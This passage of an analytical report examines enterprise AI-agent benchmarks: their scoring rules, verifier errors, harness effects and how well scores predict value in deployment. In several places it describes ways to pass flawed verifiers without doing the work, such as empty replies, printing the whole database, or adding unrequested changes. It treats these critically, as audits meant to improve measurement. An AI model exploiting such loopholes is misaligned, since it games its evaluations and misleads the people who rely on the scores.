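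Stored data gives every model identical evidence, whereas readings in the live ITBench varied from run to run. But the agent can no longer try a fix and learn from the result. That removes the choice between acting now and investigating further, which was a large part of the planning in the live version. Artificial Analysis and IBM said at launch that they would add security and cost tasks over time, but in late November the Artificial Analysis methodology page still listed only service-reliability tasks.

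The prompt also supplies a method in six phases: list the files, read the alerts, form hypotheses, test them, build a causal chain and check the conclusion. The agent still has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, but it doesn't have to work out how to run an investigation.

### What a wrong name costs

An attempt scores 0 if the agent's list of root causes omits any true cause. Otherwise its score is its precision, the share of listed names that are true causes. If a network policy caused the outage, an agent that names only the policy scores 1, and one that names the policy and two healthy services scores 1/3. An agent whose three attempts score 1, 1/3 and 0 gets the average, 0.44, for the task.

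Here is how four possible answers would score under this rule and three others. A and B are true causes, and X and Y are healthy components.

| True causes | Agent's answer | ITBench-AA | F1 | Exact match | Any correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | A, X, Y | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | A | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | A, B, X | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1 |

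The same four answers can score anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on the scoring rule. The rules also rank answers differently. Under F1, finding one of two causes scores higher than a list padded with two wrong names, but in ITBench-AA, finding only one of the two scores zero. A score of 50% on that benchmark doesn't mean the agent correctly diagnosed half the incidents.

GPT-5.5 matches the names in the agent's answer to those in the answer key, treating a pod and its deployment as the same thing. A formula then determines the score, so the model has less room for error than a judge that grades whole answers.

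Artificial Analysis and IBM say that models that investigate for a long time score poorly partly because they give wrong names. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. A long investigation may also be a sign that the agent is lost.

Naming wrong causes lowered at least one model's score only slightly. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 40.0% on the 40 public tasks and named an average of 0.45 true causes per task. An attempt earns points only if it finds every cause, and therefore at least one, so at most 45% of attempts can have earned any. Removing the penalty for wrong names would have added at most five points, so GPT-5.4 lost most of its points by missing causes.

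### Blaming the fault-injection tool

ITBench creates some of its incidents with fault-injection software called Chaos Mesh. The Chaos Mesh controller, the program that carries out the injections, does cause the failure inside the simulation. But if an agent names the controller as well as the right cause, the controller counts as a wrong name and the score falls from 1 to 1/2.

This is harder to defend because the prompt requires independent upstream causes and excludes anything that another item on the list fully explains. An agent that follows these instructions literally has a reason to name the injection software and leave out the service it disrupted, but that answer scores 0 if the answer key contains only the service.

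Real companies don't have a program breaking their systems on purpose, so the useful answer is arguably whatever an engineer would look for if the fault had arisen naturally. But the prompt doesn't mention this convention, and the answer key may not follow it consistently. The grading instructions that Artificial Analysis publishes allow a Chaos Mesh schedule, the object that sets up an injection, to match an entry in the key, which fits what Kuvshinova and Jin found in stored ITBench incidents. An agent might therefore be marked right for naming the schedule and wrong for naming the controller that carries it out. An agent that knows this difference benefits from familiarity with the benchmark, an advantage that one more sentence in the prompt would remove.

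### Scores since May

Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. By 28 November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, Step 5 Preview second with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 52.5%. With 59 tasks, the standard error of a single score can reach 6.5 points, so the order of the top three is weak evidence of which is best. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, used the fewest turns, 12.9 per task, but didn't reach the top three.

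These numbers can't be compared with the 11.4% that Jha and colleagues reported for service-reliability work in July 2025, which was the share of runs in which an agent repaired a live system. ITBench-AA gives full or partial credit for a diagnosis from files. The tasks, harness, scoring rule and models all changed between the two. ITBench-AA also has no counterpart to the 2025 scores for security and cloud cost. Running GPT-4o, the best model in the 2025 repair tests, on the new tasks would show how much of the apparent improvement came from better models.

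### Most checks passed, half the tasks failed

EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA also runs every model in Stirrup with three attempts per task, but its main score keeps the original benchmark's all-or-nothing rule. When Artificial Analysis launched it in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first, passing 79% of the individual checks and 51% of the 1,117 tasks.

Artificial Analysis explains the gap by pointing out that one missed constraint is enough to fail a task. Some of the failed attempts probably did miss only one detail, but others must have gone badly wrong. Failed checks make up 21% of the total, and all of them fall within the 49% of attempts that failed. If every task had the same number of checks, those attempts would have failed about 43% of their checks on average.

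Strict grading can also leave parts of a task unchecked. In one sample task, an agent preparing for an audit must create a copy-protected folder with four documents, including financial records that show revenue of $47.2 million. It must star the folder and share it with two auditors until 28 February. It must also mark two incidents as resolved and delete an old budget report. According to Artificial Analysis, the five checks cover the status of the incidents, whether the folder exists, how many files it contains and whether the auditors have permission to view it.

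An agent that did everything else correctly but left a fifth file in the folder would score zero, while one that created four empty documents and didn't delete the report would apparently pass. The pass rate therefore depends on which details the scoring rules check, as well as on how well the agent did the work.

### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers can also be wrong about the things they do check. The empty-reply agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks would also pass 6% of the retail tasks, according to Zhu and colleagues. Another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks pass if the agent's reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent could pass them by printing the whole database. Errors can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of desktop software, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered the best open-source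 agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how often benchmarks mark correct work as a failure. It audits 150 runs scored as failures on five benchmarks of web, office and desktop work. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected it, and in another seven the task was broken, so the failure verdict was wrong in 15.3% of runs.

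None of the 24 WorkArena failures turned out to be scoring errors, compared with five of 23 on WebArena, a test of website use. WorkArena checks the records in ServiceNow, much as EnterpriseOps-Gym checks its databases, while WebArena often compares text. This is mildly encouraging for enterprise benchmarks, although with a sample of only 24, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%.

Dong and colleagues also sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause. They attributed 35.2% to planning and specification errors, such as repeating a strategy that couldn't work, and 39.3% to poor use of feedback. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Since planning includes reacting to feedback, about three-quarters of the failures could count as planning failures. The two model judges agreed only moderately on these causes, so the exact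 shares are uncertain.

Benchmarks can also make the opposite error and pass work that contains a mistake. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) deliberately added errors to correct solutions. Adding an unrequested change often produced a confirmed false pass, but leaving out work or entering a wrong value never did. When WorkArena checked a form once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an extra field filled in. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the tests passed an agent that asked a colleague twice for the same share of a dinner bill.

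Abrich designed these errors after reading the verifiers' code, so they don't show how often agents benefit from the flaw. Adding a check for duplicates changed none of the verdicts in 13 earlier agent runs that AppWorld had passed. The flaw probably has little effect on current scores, but a company would care about even a rare duplicate payment request.

Flaws like these are common in other recent benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that found at least one defect in the verifiers of 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the correct solution with one piece removed. The auditors supported every finding with a counterexample that they ran through the real verifier. This proves that the verifiers can be fooled, but not that any agent on the leaderboard fooled them.

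### The same model in a better harness

The harness can change a score by more than any of the grading errors found on enterprise benchmarks. Esakkiraja and colleagues built StarHarness, a system that improves a harness automatically and leaves the model alone. It works in four steps:

1. The agent runs the benchmark in ordinary Stirrup, and the researchers group the tasks by score and type of failure.
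2. They let a second agent, the proposer, read the records of some tasks and hold others out for the final test.
3. The proposer suggests one change to the prompt, the tools or another part of the harness.
4. StarHarness keeps the change if it turns a chosen failure into a success and then raises the average score, normally on a further set of tasks that the proposer can't see.

The proposer may not write answers or the verifiers' content into the harness. GPT-5.4 served as both the agent and the proposer, and the researchers then gave the finished harnesses to other models without further tuning. Each cell below shows the scores in ordinary Stirrup and in the tuned harness.

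| Model | ITBench-AA, 40 public tasks | EnterpriseOps-Gym, 103 ITSM tasks | AutomationBench, 100 finance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% → 75.0% | 23.3% → 43.7% | 57.1% → 83.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% → 79.4% | 13.6% → 31.1% | 29.6% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% → 78.7% | 37.8% → 48.5% | 59.6% → 84.9% |
| Qwen 27B (3.5 on ITBench-AA, 3.6 elsewhere) | 25.6% → 70.0% | 18.2% → 38.8% | 48.2% → 75.5% |

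GPT-5.4 gained 35 points on ITBench-AA after four accepted changes to the harness. By comparison, the best score on the full benchmark rose by about nine points between May and November, when the models changed but the harness didn't. The four models' scores spanned 25 points in ordinary Stirrup and nine in the tuned harness, where the small GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than both larger GPT models. A better harness could therefore make up for most of the apparent difference between models on this benchmark.

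One of the four changes helps explain this. It gives the agent an overview that uses the evidence to rank likely upstream causes, so the harness now does part of the diagnosis. That is useful engineering, but it means the 79.4% score is a weaker measure of GPT-5.4-mini's own ability to plan an investigation.

On EnterpriseOps-Gym, many of the changes fixed problems in how the agent communicates with its tools. For example, the server rejects some requests that contain empty or null values, so the tuned harness removes those values before sending. Other changes spelled out conventions, such as the rule that a ticket's priority has to change together with its impact and urgency. The average number of turns fell from 18.1 to 9.9.

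Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 41.7% in the same comparison, almost as much as the tuned harness, without any tuning on these tasks. Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute this to Codex tidying up tool descriptions by default. If they are right, GPT-5.4 lost many points with ordinary Stirrup because of badly formatted requests, which have little to do with planning.

GPT-5.4 also improved on held-out tasks, which the proposer had not used, gaining 31.7 points on ITBench-AA, 15.1 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 29.3 on AutomationBench. This rules out memorized answers as the main explanation, but not familiarity with the environment, because the held-out tasks use the same demonstration shop, databases and simulated apps. The EnterpriseOps-Gym gain is also less certain than it looks, because it may amount to only three or four tasks. If every task was either used by the proposer or held out, the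 published averages imply that only about 24 of the 103 tasks were held out.

### Tools, a browser or a terminal

How a harness lets an agent act can matter as much as its prompts. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents. One called ready-made tools, such as "create incident", another clicked through a web browser, and the third wrote commands in a terminal and sent them directly to the software's programming interface. The researchers tested all three with the same four models on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab (which manages software projects) and ERPNext (which manages business records such as invoices).

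| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% |

Moving from ready-made tools to a terminal raised scores by 35 to 40 points, while the best and worst models were never more than 11 points apart when they used the same interface. The ranking also changed with the interface. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with a browser and second with a terminal.

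Most of the gap came from the tools that were available. On ServiceNow, the tool-using agents had 83 tools but succeeded on only 11.5% to 18.5% of tasks, because many tasks needed an action that no tool could perform. Offering the agents a single general tool for sending any request to the software closed nearly the whole gap. A low score in the first column is therefore poor evidence of bad planning. EnterpriseOps-Gym avoids this problem by supplying every tool a task needs, though it can't avoid rigid rules about how the agent fills in each tool's inputs.

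The browser and terminal agents had similar averages but often succeeded on different tasks. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the terminal agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 that the browser agent with the same model failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Some of this difference is chance, since the same agent's results vary between runs, but some comes from the interface. For example, an administrator can temporarily act as another user with two clicks in the browser, but the terminal agent failed every task of this kind because the feature depends on browser cookies.

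Bechard and colleagues also let the terminal agent keep notes as it worked through the tasks in order. Its success rate rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 1.6 on GitLab. The notes mostly recorded field names, valid values and other pitfalls, so the agent became familiar with the environment during the test. They helped least on GitLab, whose interface the model seemed to know already. If a benchmark erases the agent's memory after each task, this familiarity raises the score only when the model acquired it in training.

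### Why the top score has barely moved

On 2 December, Artificial Analysis still ranked Claude Fable 5 first on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA with 51.1%, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4%. The leading score had hardly changed in five months, although newer models had been added, including GPT-6.2 Astra on at least its low and medium reasoning settings.

The tasks may just be hard. At launch, Artificial Analysis reported success rates of 26% for HR and 28% for IT service management, compared with 58% for email. But HR and IT service management also have the most rules that could be ambiguous, so the low scores there could come from real difficulty, faulty checks, or both.

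Faulty checks have lowered scores before. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems that experts had already screened. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

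Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of EnterpriseOps-Gym's checks. Turing's *Powering ServiceNow's EnterpriseOps-Gym* describes reviews of correctness, feasibility and consistency, but Turing supplied the tasks. If 15.3% of the top model's failures were scored wrongly, as in the audit by Dong and colleagues, correcting them would raise its score from 51% to about 58%.

That rate may be too low for today's agents, because faulty checks cause a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose 8 of 100 tasks have a check that rejects every correct answer. An agent that can solve 20% of the tasks would be marked as failing about 82, including fewer than two that it solved correctly. An agent that can solve 90% would be marked as failing about 17, including about seven that it solved correctly.

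Differences between models suggest that the tasks and checks don't cap scores at 51%. In July, GPT-5.5 ranked first in customer service but 20th of 28 in team chat. A company that could pick the best model for each department would do better than with any single model on the leaderboard.

The Stirrup harness is another possible cause. Changing the harness raised GPT-5.4's ITSM score by about 20 points while the tasks, checks and model stayed the same, which is more direct evidence than any other explanation has. But the harness better explains why a score is low than why it stays flat, since newer models should get better at recovering from rejected requests.

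Artificial Analysis could narrow this down by listing the tasks in its existing results that no model has passed. Specialists could then attempt those tasks without seeing the checks. If their work failed too, the checks would be at fault. If it passed, researchers could rerun the leading models on the same tasks in a harness that cleans up the models' requests, and see how many failures remained.

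## Whether a high score predicts usefulness in deployment

Even if a benchmark had no leaks, no faulty checks and a harness that suited every model, its scores would leave out most of what a company needs to know. For example, two agents might each resolve 80% of refund tickets, yet few shops would want the second. The first costs ten cents a ticket, and when it fails, it leaves the ticket open and asks for help. The second costs $5 a ticket, and when it fails, it refunds the wrong customer and closes the ticket.

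A success rate doesn't measure whether an agent is cheap to run, gives consistent results, follows company rules, or makes errors that someone can catch before they do harm, and a company needs all of these. It also usually describes an agent working alone, which isn't how most companies use one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

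### The measures in "Beyond Accuracy"

Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes reporting five things about an enterprise agent: cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability (CLEAR for short). Efficacy is the usual success rate. The other four have their own measures:

- **Cost:** the success rate divided by the dollars spent per task, and the total cost divided by the number of successes.
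- **Latency:** the share of tasks the agent finishes within a time limit, such as three seconds for customer support.
- **Assurance:** 1 − (rule violations / actions to which a rule applied), along with tests of security.
- **Reliability:** how often the agent succeeds several times in a row. Mehta calls eight successes in a row "pass@8", but it is the measure that τ-bench calls pass^8.

Mehta tested six agents on 300 tasks and ran 60 of them ten times each to measure reliability. The cost per success below is calculated from the two columns before it.

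| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success | Rule adherence | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | $6.91 | 0.91 | 61.2% |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | $3.97 | 0.89 | 58.3% |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | $1.72 | 0.88 | 64.5% |
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | $0.38 | 0.93 | 72.8% |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | $2.72 | 0.82 | 55.7% |
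| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | $0.45 | 0.85 | 52.1% |

Reflexion would rank first on a leaderboard of success rates. It costs $4.81 more per task than ReAct-GPT-o3 and succeeds on 5.4 more tasks per 100, so each extra success costs about $89, which might be worth paying for a legal filing but not for a refund.

The paper's best-known figure is a fiftyfold difference in cost, from $0.10 to $5.00 a task, between agents of similar accuracy. This figure seems to come from an earlier study that Mehta cites, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). Mehta's own agents differ about nineteenfold in cost, which is still a large gap for a difference of about five points in accuracy.

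Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. Domain-Tuned succeeds eight times in a row more often than it succeeds once, which is impossible on the same tasks. The smaller sample could explain this, but the text describes the figure as a drop. Weighted by the number of tasks, the breakdown by type of work also gives Domain-Tuned 73.4% and ReAct-GPT4 70.5%, which reverses their order in the totals. The cost gaps are too large for errors of this size to matter, but the small differences in accuracy are unreliable.

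Mehta also reports that the five measures together predict "production success" better than accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.41. "Production success" here means 15 experts' ratings of how ready the agents were for deployment, and no company actually deployed them. The result shows that people who run such projects care about more than accuracy, but it doesn't show that the agents they rated highest would have performed better in deployment.

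By default, the combined score is an average with equal weights, so an agent's low cost can make up for its rule violations. Mehta describes rule violations as hard failures, and a company that agrees should set a minimum for rule adherence before it compares agents on anything else.

Current agents still differ a lot in price. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared agents that diagnose failures. One setup reached 85.6% accuracy for about five cents a case, while the most accurate reached 88.9% for about 26 cents. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore costs roughly $6, far less than an outage.

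Time matters more in this case. The most accurate setup took 277 seconds per case, while another reached 85.6% accuracy in 45 seconds. If engineers wait for the answer, the slower agent adds 232 seconds to every incident and gives 3.3 more correct diagnoses per 100. That is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis prolongs an outage by more than about two hours (232 / 0.033 seconds).

### Consistency

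If an agent's attempts at a task were independent, its chance of k successes in a row would be pᵏ, where p is its success rate. Mehta suggests that critical work needs at least an 80% chance of eight successes in a row, which would require a success rate of at least 0.8^(1/8), or about 97%.

Real failures aren't independent. If they were, an agent with a 72% success rate would succeed eight times in a row about 7% of the time, but Mehta's agents did so 52% to 73% of the time. The older GPT-4 agents on τ-bench, which Mehta also cites, succeeded about 60% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all eight, where independence would predict less than 2%.

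This happens because failures cluster on certain tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 72 kinds of ticket and never solves another 28. Its success rate is 72%, and so is its chance of solving the same randomly chosen ticket eight times in a row. A second agent might have a 72% chance on every kind of ticket. A company could give its staff the 28 kinds the first agent can't solve and trust the agent with the rest, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent. Most agents fall between these two, as ITBench's repeated runs showed.

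Clustering also has a drawback, because an agent that misreads the refund rule will misread it for every customer whose case depends on it. A company may therefore discover hundreds of identical mistakes at once. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers wouldn't reveal them.

Different tasks within one project fit the formula more closely. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) tested agents on 300 invented company projects, each of which had to pass a series of reviews on matters such as security, contracts and purchasing. There were 1,700 reviews in total, an average of between five and six per project.

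| Model | Single reviews done correctly | Whole projects done correctly | Whole projects if failures were independent (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.98% | 76.92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.29% | 42.33% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.18% | 24.67% | 18% |

The last column raises each single-review rate to the power of 5.67, the average number of reviews, which treats the reviews as independent. The actual results are only a little higher. This makes sense, because a model that struggles with contracts may have no trouble with network security, whereas eight attempts at one ticket share the same difficulty. A score for single tasks can therefore overstate how well an agent will complete a chain of them.

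An ordinary program given the same rules and structured facts passed all 1,700 reviews. A company with rules this explicit might not need a language model to apply them.

### When an agent is worth using

A simple formula combines these considerations. Let V be the value of a success, E the cost of an error that nobody notices, R the cost of reviewing one result and C the price of one run. Let p be the success rate and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The average gain per task is

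pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)E − R − C

When the reviewer catches an error, an employee does the task the old way, so the company loses only the cost of running the agent and reviewing its work.

An agent with a lower score can be worth more in deployment if its mistakes are easier to catch. Suppose a correctly handled refund ticket saves $8 of staff time, an unnoticed error costs $60, a review costs $1.50 and a run costs $0.50. (These values are invented.) Agent A succeeds 80% of the time and makes obvious mistakes, so the reviewer catches 90% of them. Its net value per ticket is $6.40 − $1.20 − $1.50 − $0.50 = $3.20. Agent B succeeds 90% of the time, but its mistakes look plausible and the reviewer catches only half. Its net value per ticket is $7.20 − $3.00 − $1.50 − $0.50 = $2.20.

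Setting the gain to zero gives the lowest success rate at which the agent pays for itself:

p = ((1 − d)E + R + C) / (V + (1 − d)E)

| Arrangement | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 90% of errors | 57% |
| Reviewer catches 50% of errors | 84% |
| No review | 89% |
| Reviewer catches 50%, and an unnoticed error costs $600 | 98% |

A benchmark score of 75% would therefore be high enough for the first arrangement but too low for the others, even if the agent did as well at work as on the test. When the work is cheap, the price of a run can also determine whether an agent is worth using. At $5.00 a run, agent A would lose $1.30 on every ticket. When an unnoticed error costs $600, the share of errors that someone catches matters much more than a few dollars per run.

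Unlike Canale's account of human work, the formula leaves out upkeep and treats all tasks as equally long. If an agent passes the hardest 20% of cases to people, and those cases take twice as long as average, people still do 40% of the original work. If they also need 50% more time on each of those cases, perhaps because they have to work out what the agent has already tried, that rises to 60%. Automating 80% of the cases would then save at most 40% of the labour.

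Maintenance adds the most time per task when the task is rare. In another of Canale's examples, a team spends 120 hours a month on five reviews of the same kind. An agent shortens the reviews but needs 66 hours of maintenance a month, which brings the total to 174 hours. These inputs are also invented, so the example shows only that maintenance can turn a saving into a loss, not how often this happens.

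### Tasks from a real workplace

Building a test from work that employees have given to an agent can bring it closer to deployment. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an AI start-up of more than 100 people. Between March and May 2026 its staff sent requests and files to an agent through their chat system and got finished documents back.

The researchers recovered 5,291 task records by splitting and merging the conversations. They discarded tasks whose files they couldn't recover, that depended on outside networks, or that made no sense without the rest of the conversation. They rewrote each remaining task as a single request, added scoring rules, and checked that it would run in an isolated copy of the workspace. This left 852 tasks, about 16% of the records. People then checked 120 of them.

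Software checks that the agent delivered the right kind of file and that the file opens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then grades qualities such as accuracy and practical usefulness. The best of 32 harness-model combinations, GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored 0.663 on the audited subset. This is an average quality score, so it doesn't mean two-thirds of the documents were ready to use. Extra spending helped a lot among the cheapest agents and much less among the expensive ones.

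The grading model's scores are doubtful for visual work. Its rankings agreed well with people's on 24 text results (a rank correlation of 0.79), but not on 24 visual results, such as slides and web pages (−0.26). The unaudited tasks also seem easier than the audited ones, or more generously graded. GPT-5.5 scored 0.766 on all 852 tasks in a different harness, while no combination of model and harness exceeded 0.663 on the audited tasks.

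The source of the tasks creates a bias that auditing can't remove. Employees had already chosen to use the agent for them, and people tend to stop using a tool for jobs it does badly, so the tasks are probably better suited to agents than the company's work as a whole. The filters likely added to this bias by removing tasks that need a live system or a long exchange with a colleague. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if staff gave the agent the tedious jobs that nobody wanted.

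*AlphaEval* (2026) instead turned companies' stated requirements into 94 tasks. The best agent scored 64.41 out of 100, and scores by field ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Both benchmarks match the test more closely to the work, but neither reports what happened when a company relied on the results. Zhong and colleagues may be able to find out, because the original records could show which documents employees accepted or sent back.

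### Do scores track results?

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check whether benchmarks predict the outcomes they are supposed to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour.

The most direct comparison of benchmark scores with usefulness comes from programming. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied 15,000 users of the coding agent OpenHands. They randomly assigned each conversation to a version of the agent, asked users to rate its work from one to five stars, and compared the ratings with the versions' scores on seven benchmarks with similar tasks.

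GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task. Benchmark results and user ratings differed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19.0% on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower. They agreed on administrative tasks, the category closest to office work, where Claude was slightly ahead both on the benchmark, TheAgentCompany, and in user ratings.

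The paper's correlations are weaker evidence than these examples. Differences in benchmark scores between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 correlated with differences in ratings at 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the paper reports a correlation of −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, but recalculating it from the table's seven pairs of numbers gives about +0.30. With only seven points, none of these values is statistically distinguishable from zero. Users also rated only about 5% of sessions, and a satisfied user may have accepted faulty code.

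*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, meaning how well their rank on the published tasks predicts their rank on different ones. Its main evidence is a competition among 149 teams on an IBM benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. Public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning part and at −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution part.

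Patel and colleagues conclude that overall scores don't predict performance in deployment. The competition can't show that, because the hidden ranking also came from a test rather than deployment. The execution result is also compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one. The planning result suggests that a public ranking helps somewhat to predict performance on new tasks, although average planning scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks.

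No published study appears to link ITBench scores to production results. Such a study would need ITBench scores for a group of agents and a record of how each one handled a company's real incidents, but companies seldom deploy several rival agents for the same job.

### Incident response

Two large companies have published results from agents that diagnose live failures. Neither result is an independent measurement, because each company helped build the agent and supplied the data.

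*KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds the causes of failures at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 200,000 small services. On 300 past failures, the agent's first choice was the right service in 88% of cases and the right type of fault in 79%. From October 2025 to March 2026, it got both right in 82% of 483 live emergencies. The average time to find a cause fell from about 52 minutes before deployment to 11.8 minutes.

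The agent did slightly better in live use than in the test, where it can't have got both right in more than 79% of cases. This is the best available sign that a test can predict performance at work. But the test used the company's own past failures, so the result is weak evidence about a benchmark built on a demonstration shop. It also covers only one agent, so we can't tell whether the better of two agents would have scored higher on the test. Diagnosis time fell between the two periods, but other improvements in the second could have contributed.

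Meta's agent was less accurate but still seems to have helped. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Diviner* that the agent identified the exact cause in 45% of the incidents they could score and gave engineers a useful direction in 60%. Incidents in which engineers used the agent took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation in teams that had added their own diagnostic procedures, and between zero and 10% less in teams that hadn't.

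Nobody assigned incidents to the agent at random, so engineers may have used it for the kinds of problem it handles well. Teams that write good procedures may also resolve incidents faster even without the agent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and the mix of incidents could explain part of the difference. If the contrast between teams is real, it fits the evidence from OpenRCA that local knowledge contributes a great deal to diagnosis, and a general benchmark can't measure that contribution.

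The agent only advises, and engineers decide on the repair. A wrong suggestion wastes only the time an engineer takes to check it, so an exact diagnosis in fewer than half of incidents may be quite good for an agent that offers a first hypothesis after about seven minutes. The same accuracy would be far too low for an agent that repaired systems unsupervised.

### Security operations

The strongest study design comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent being tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and asked them to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the emails in the agent's order, with its verdicts and reasons. The third saw the same order but didn't know an agent was involved.

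Analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes (it made none on the original 93 emails) and that analysts skip every email it calls harmless. With an agent that is right about 80% of the time and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain falls to about threefold. About 83% of the improvement came from sorting and shortening the queue.

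Bono also planted errors by attaching a "not malicious" verdict to dangerous emails. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. The wrong verdict thus lowers d in the break-even formula from 83% to 54%. With the invented refund figures, this would raise the success rate needed to break even from 67% to 83%. A company may considerably overestimate the value of human review if it bases its estimate on how well its staff work alone.

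Bono instead concludes that analysts needn't review emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. This saves time, but then nobody catches the attacks the agent misses. With the less accurate agent, this arrangement caught 70% of malicious emails and unaided analysts caught 79%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Interviews in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) suggest that as practitioners hand more work to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks missed because people trust the model too much.

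The trial is good evidence about how an agent changes analysts' work. It took place in a survey tool with prepared files, so it doesn't show how many real attacks the product stops.

### Cloud costs

The evidence on cloud costs is the most limited. Meta (2026) says its efficiency programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, and that automated diagnosis can reduce about ten hours of investigation to 30 minutes. The power figure covers the whole programme, and Meta doesn't separate the agents' contribution from the engineers'. The word "can" also leaves open how often investigations speed up that much.

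In the State of FinOps 2026 survey by the FinOps Foundation, an industry body, 81% of practitioners called AI an important productivity tool. That shows they value AI, but not that their bills fell. To measure savings, a company could apply an agent's advice to a random half of its applications and compare the two halves' bills and response times.

### What companies say they trust

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey from August 2026. Among respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents, 32% let some changes go live based on automated tests alone, and another 24% were building towards it. Together they made up 56%, compared with 75% in July.

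The August survey had 140 respondents, who were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. About 16% of them worked at companies without such agents. The July survey had different respondents. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about nine points. The survey is therefore evidence of these respondents' attitudes, but it doesn't show that automated tests became less accurate or that companies in general changed their practice.

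Among respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed and then failed in front of customers in the past year. This is a reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee, but it isn't a failure rate, because a company that had trouble with one of 50 released features counts the same as a company whose only release failed. The figure also excludes faulty agents that the tests stopped.

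### What a cheap test can still do

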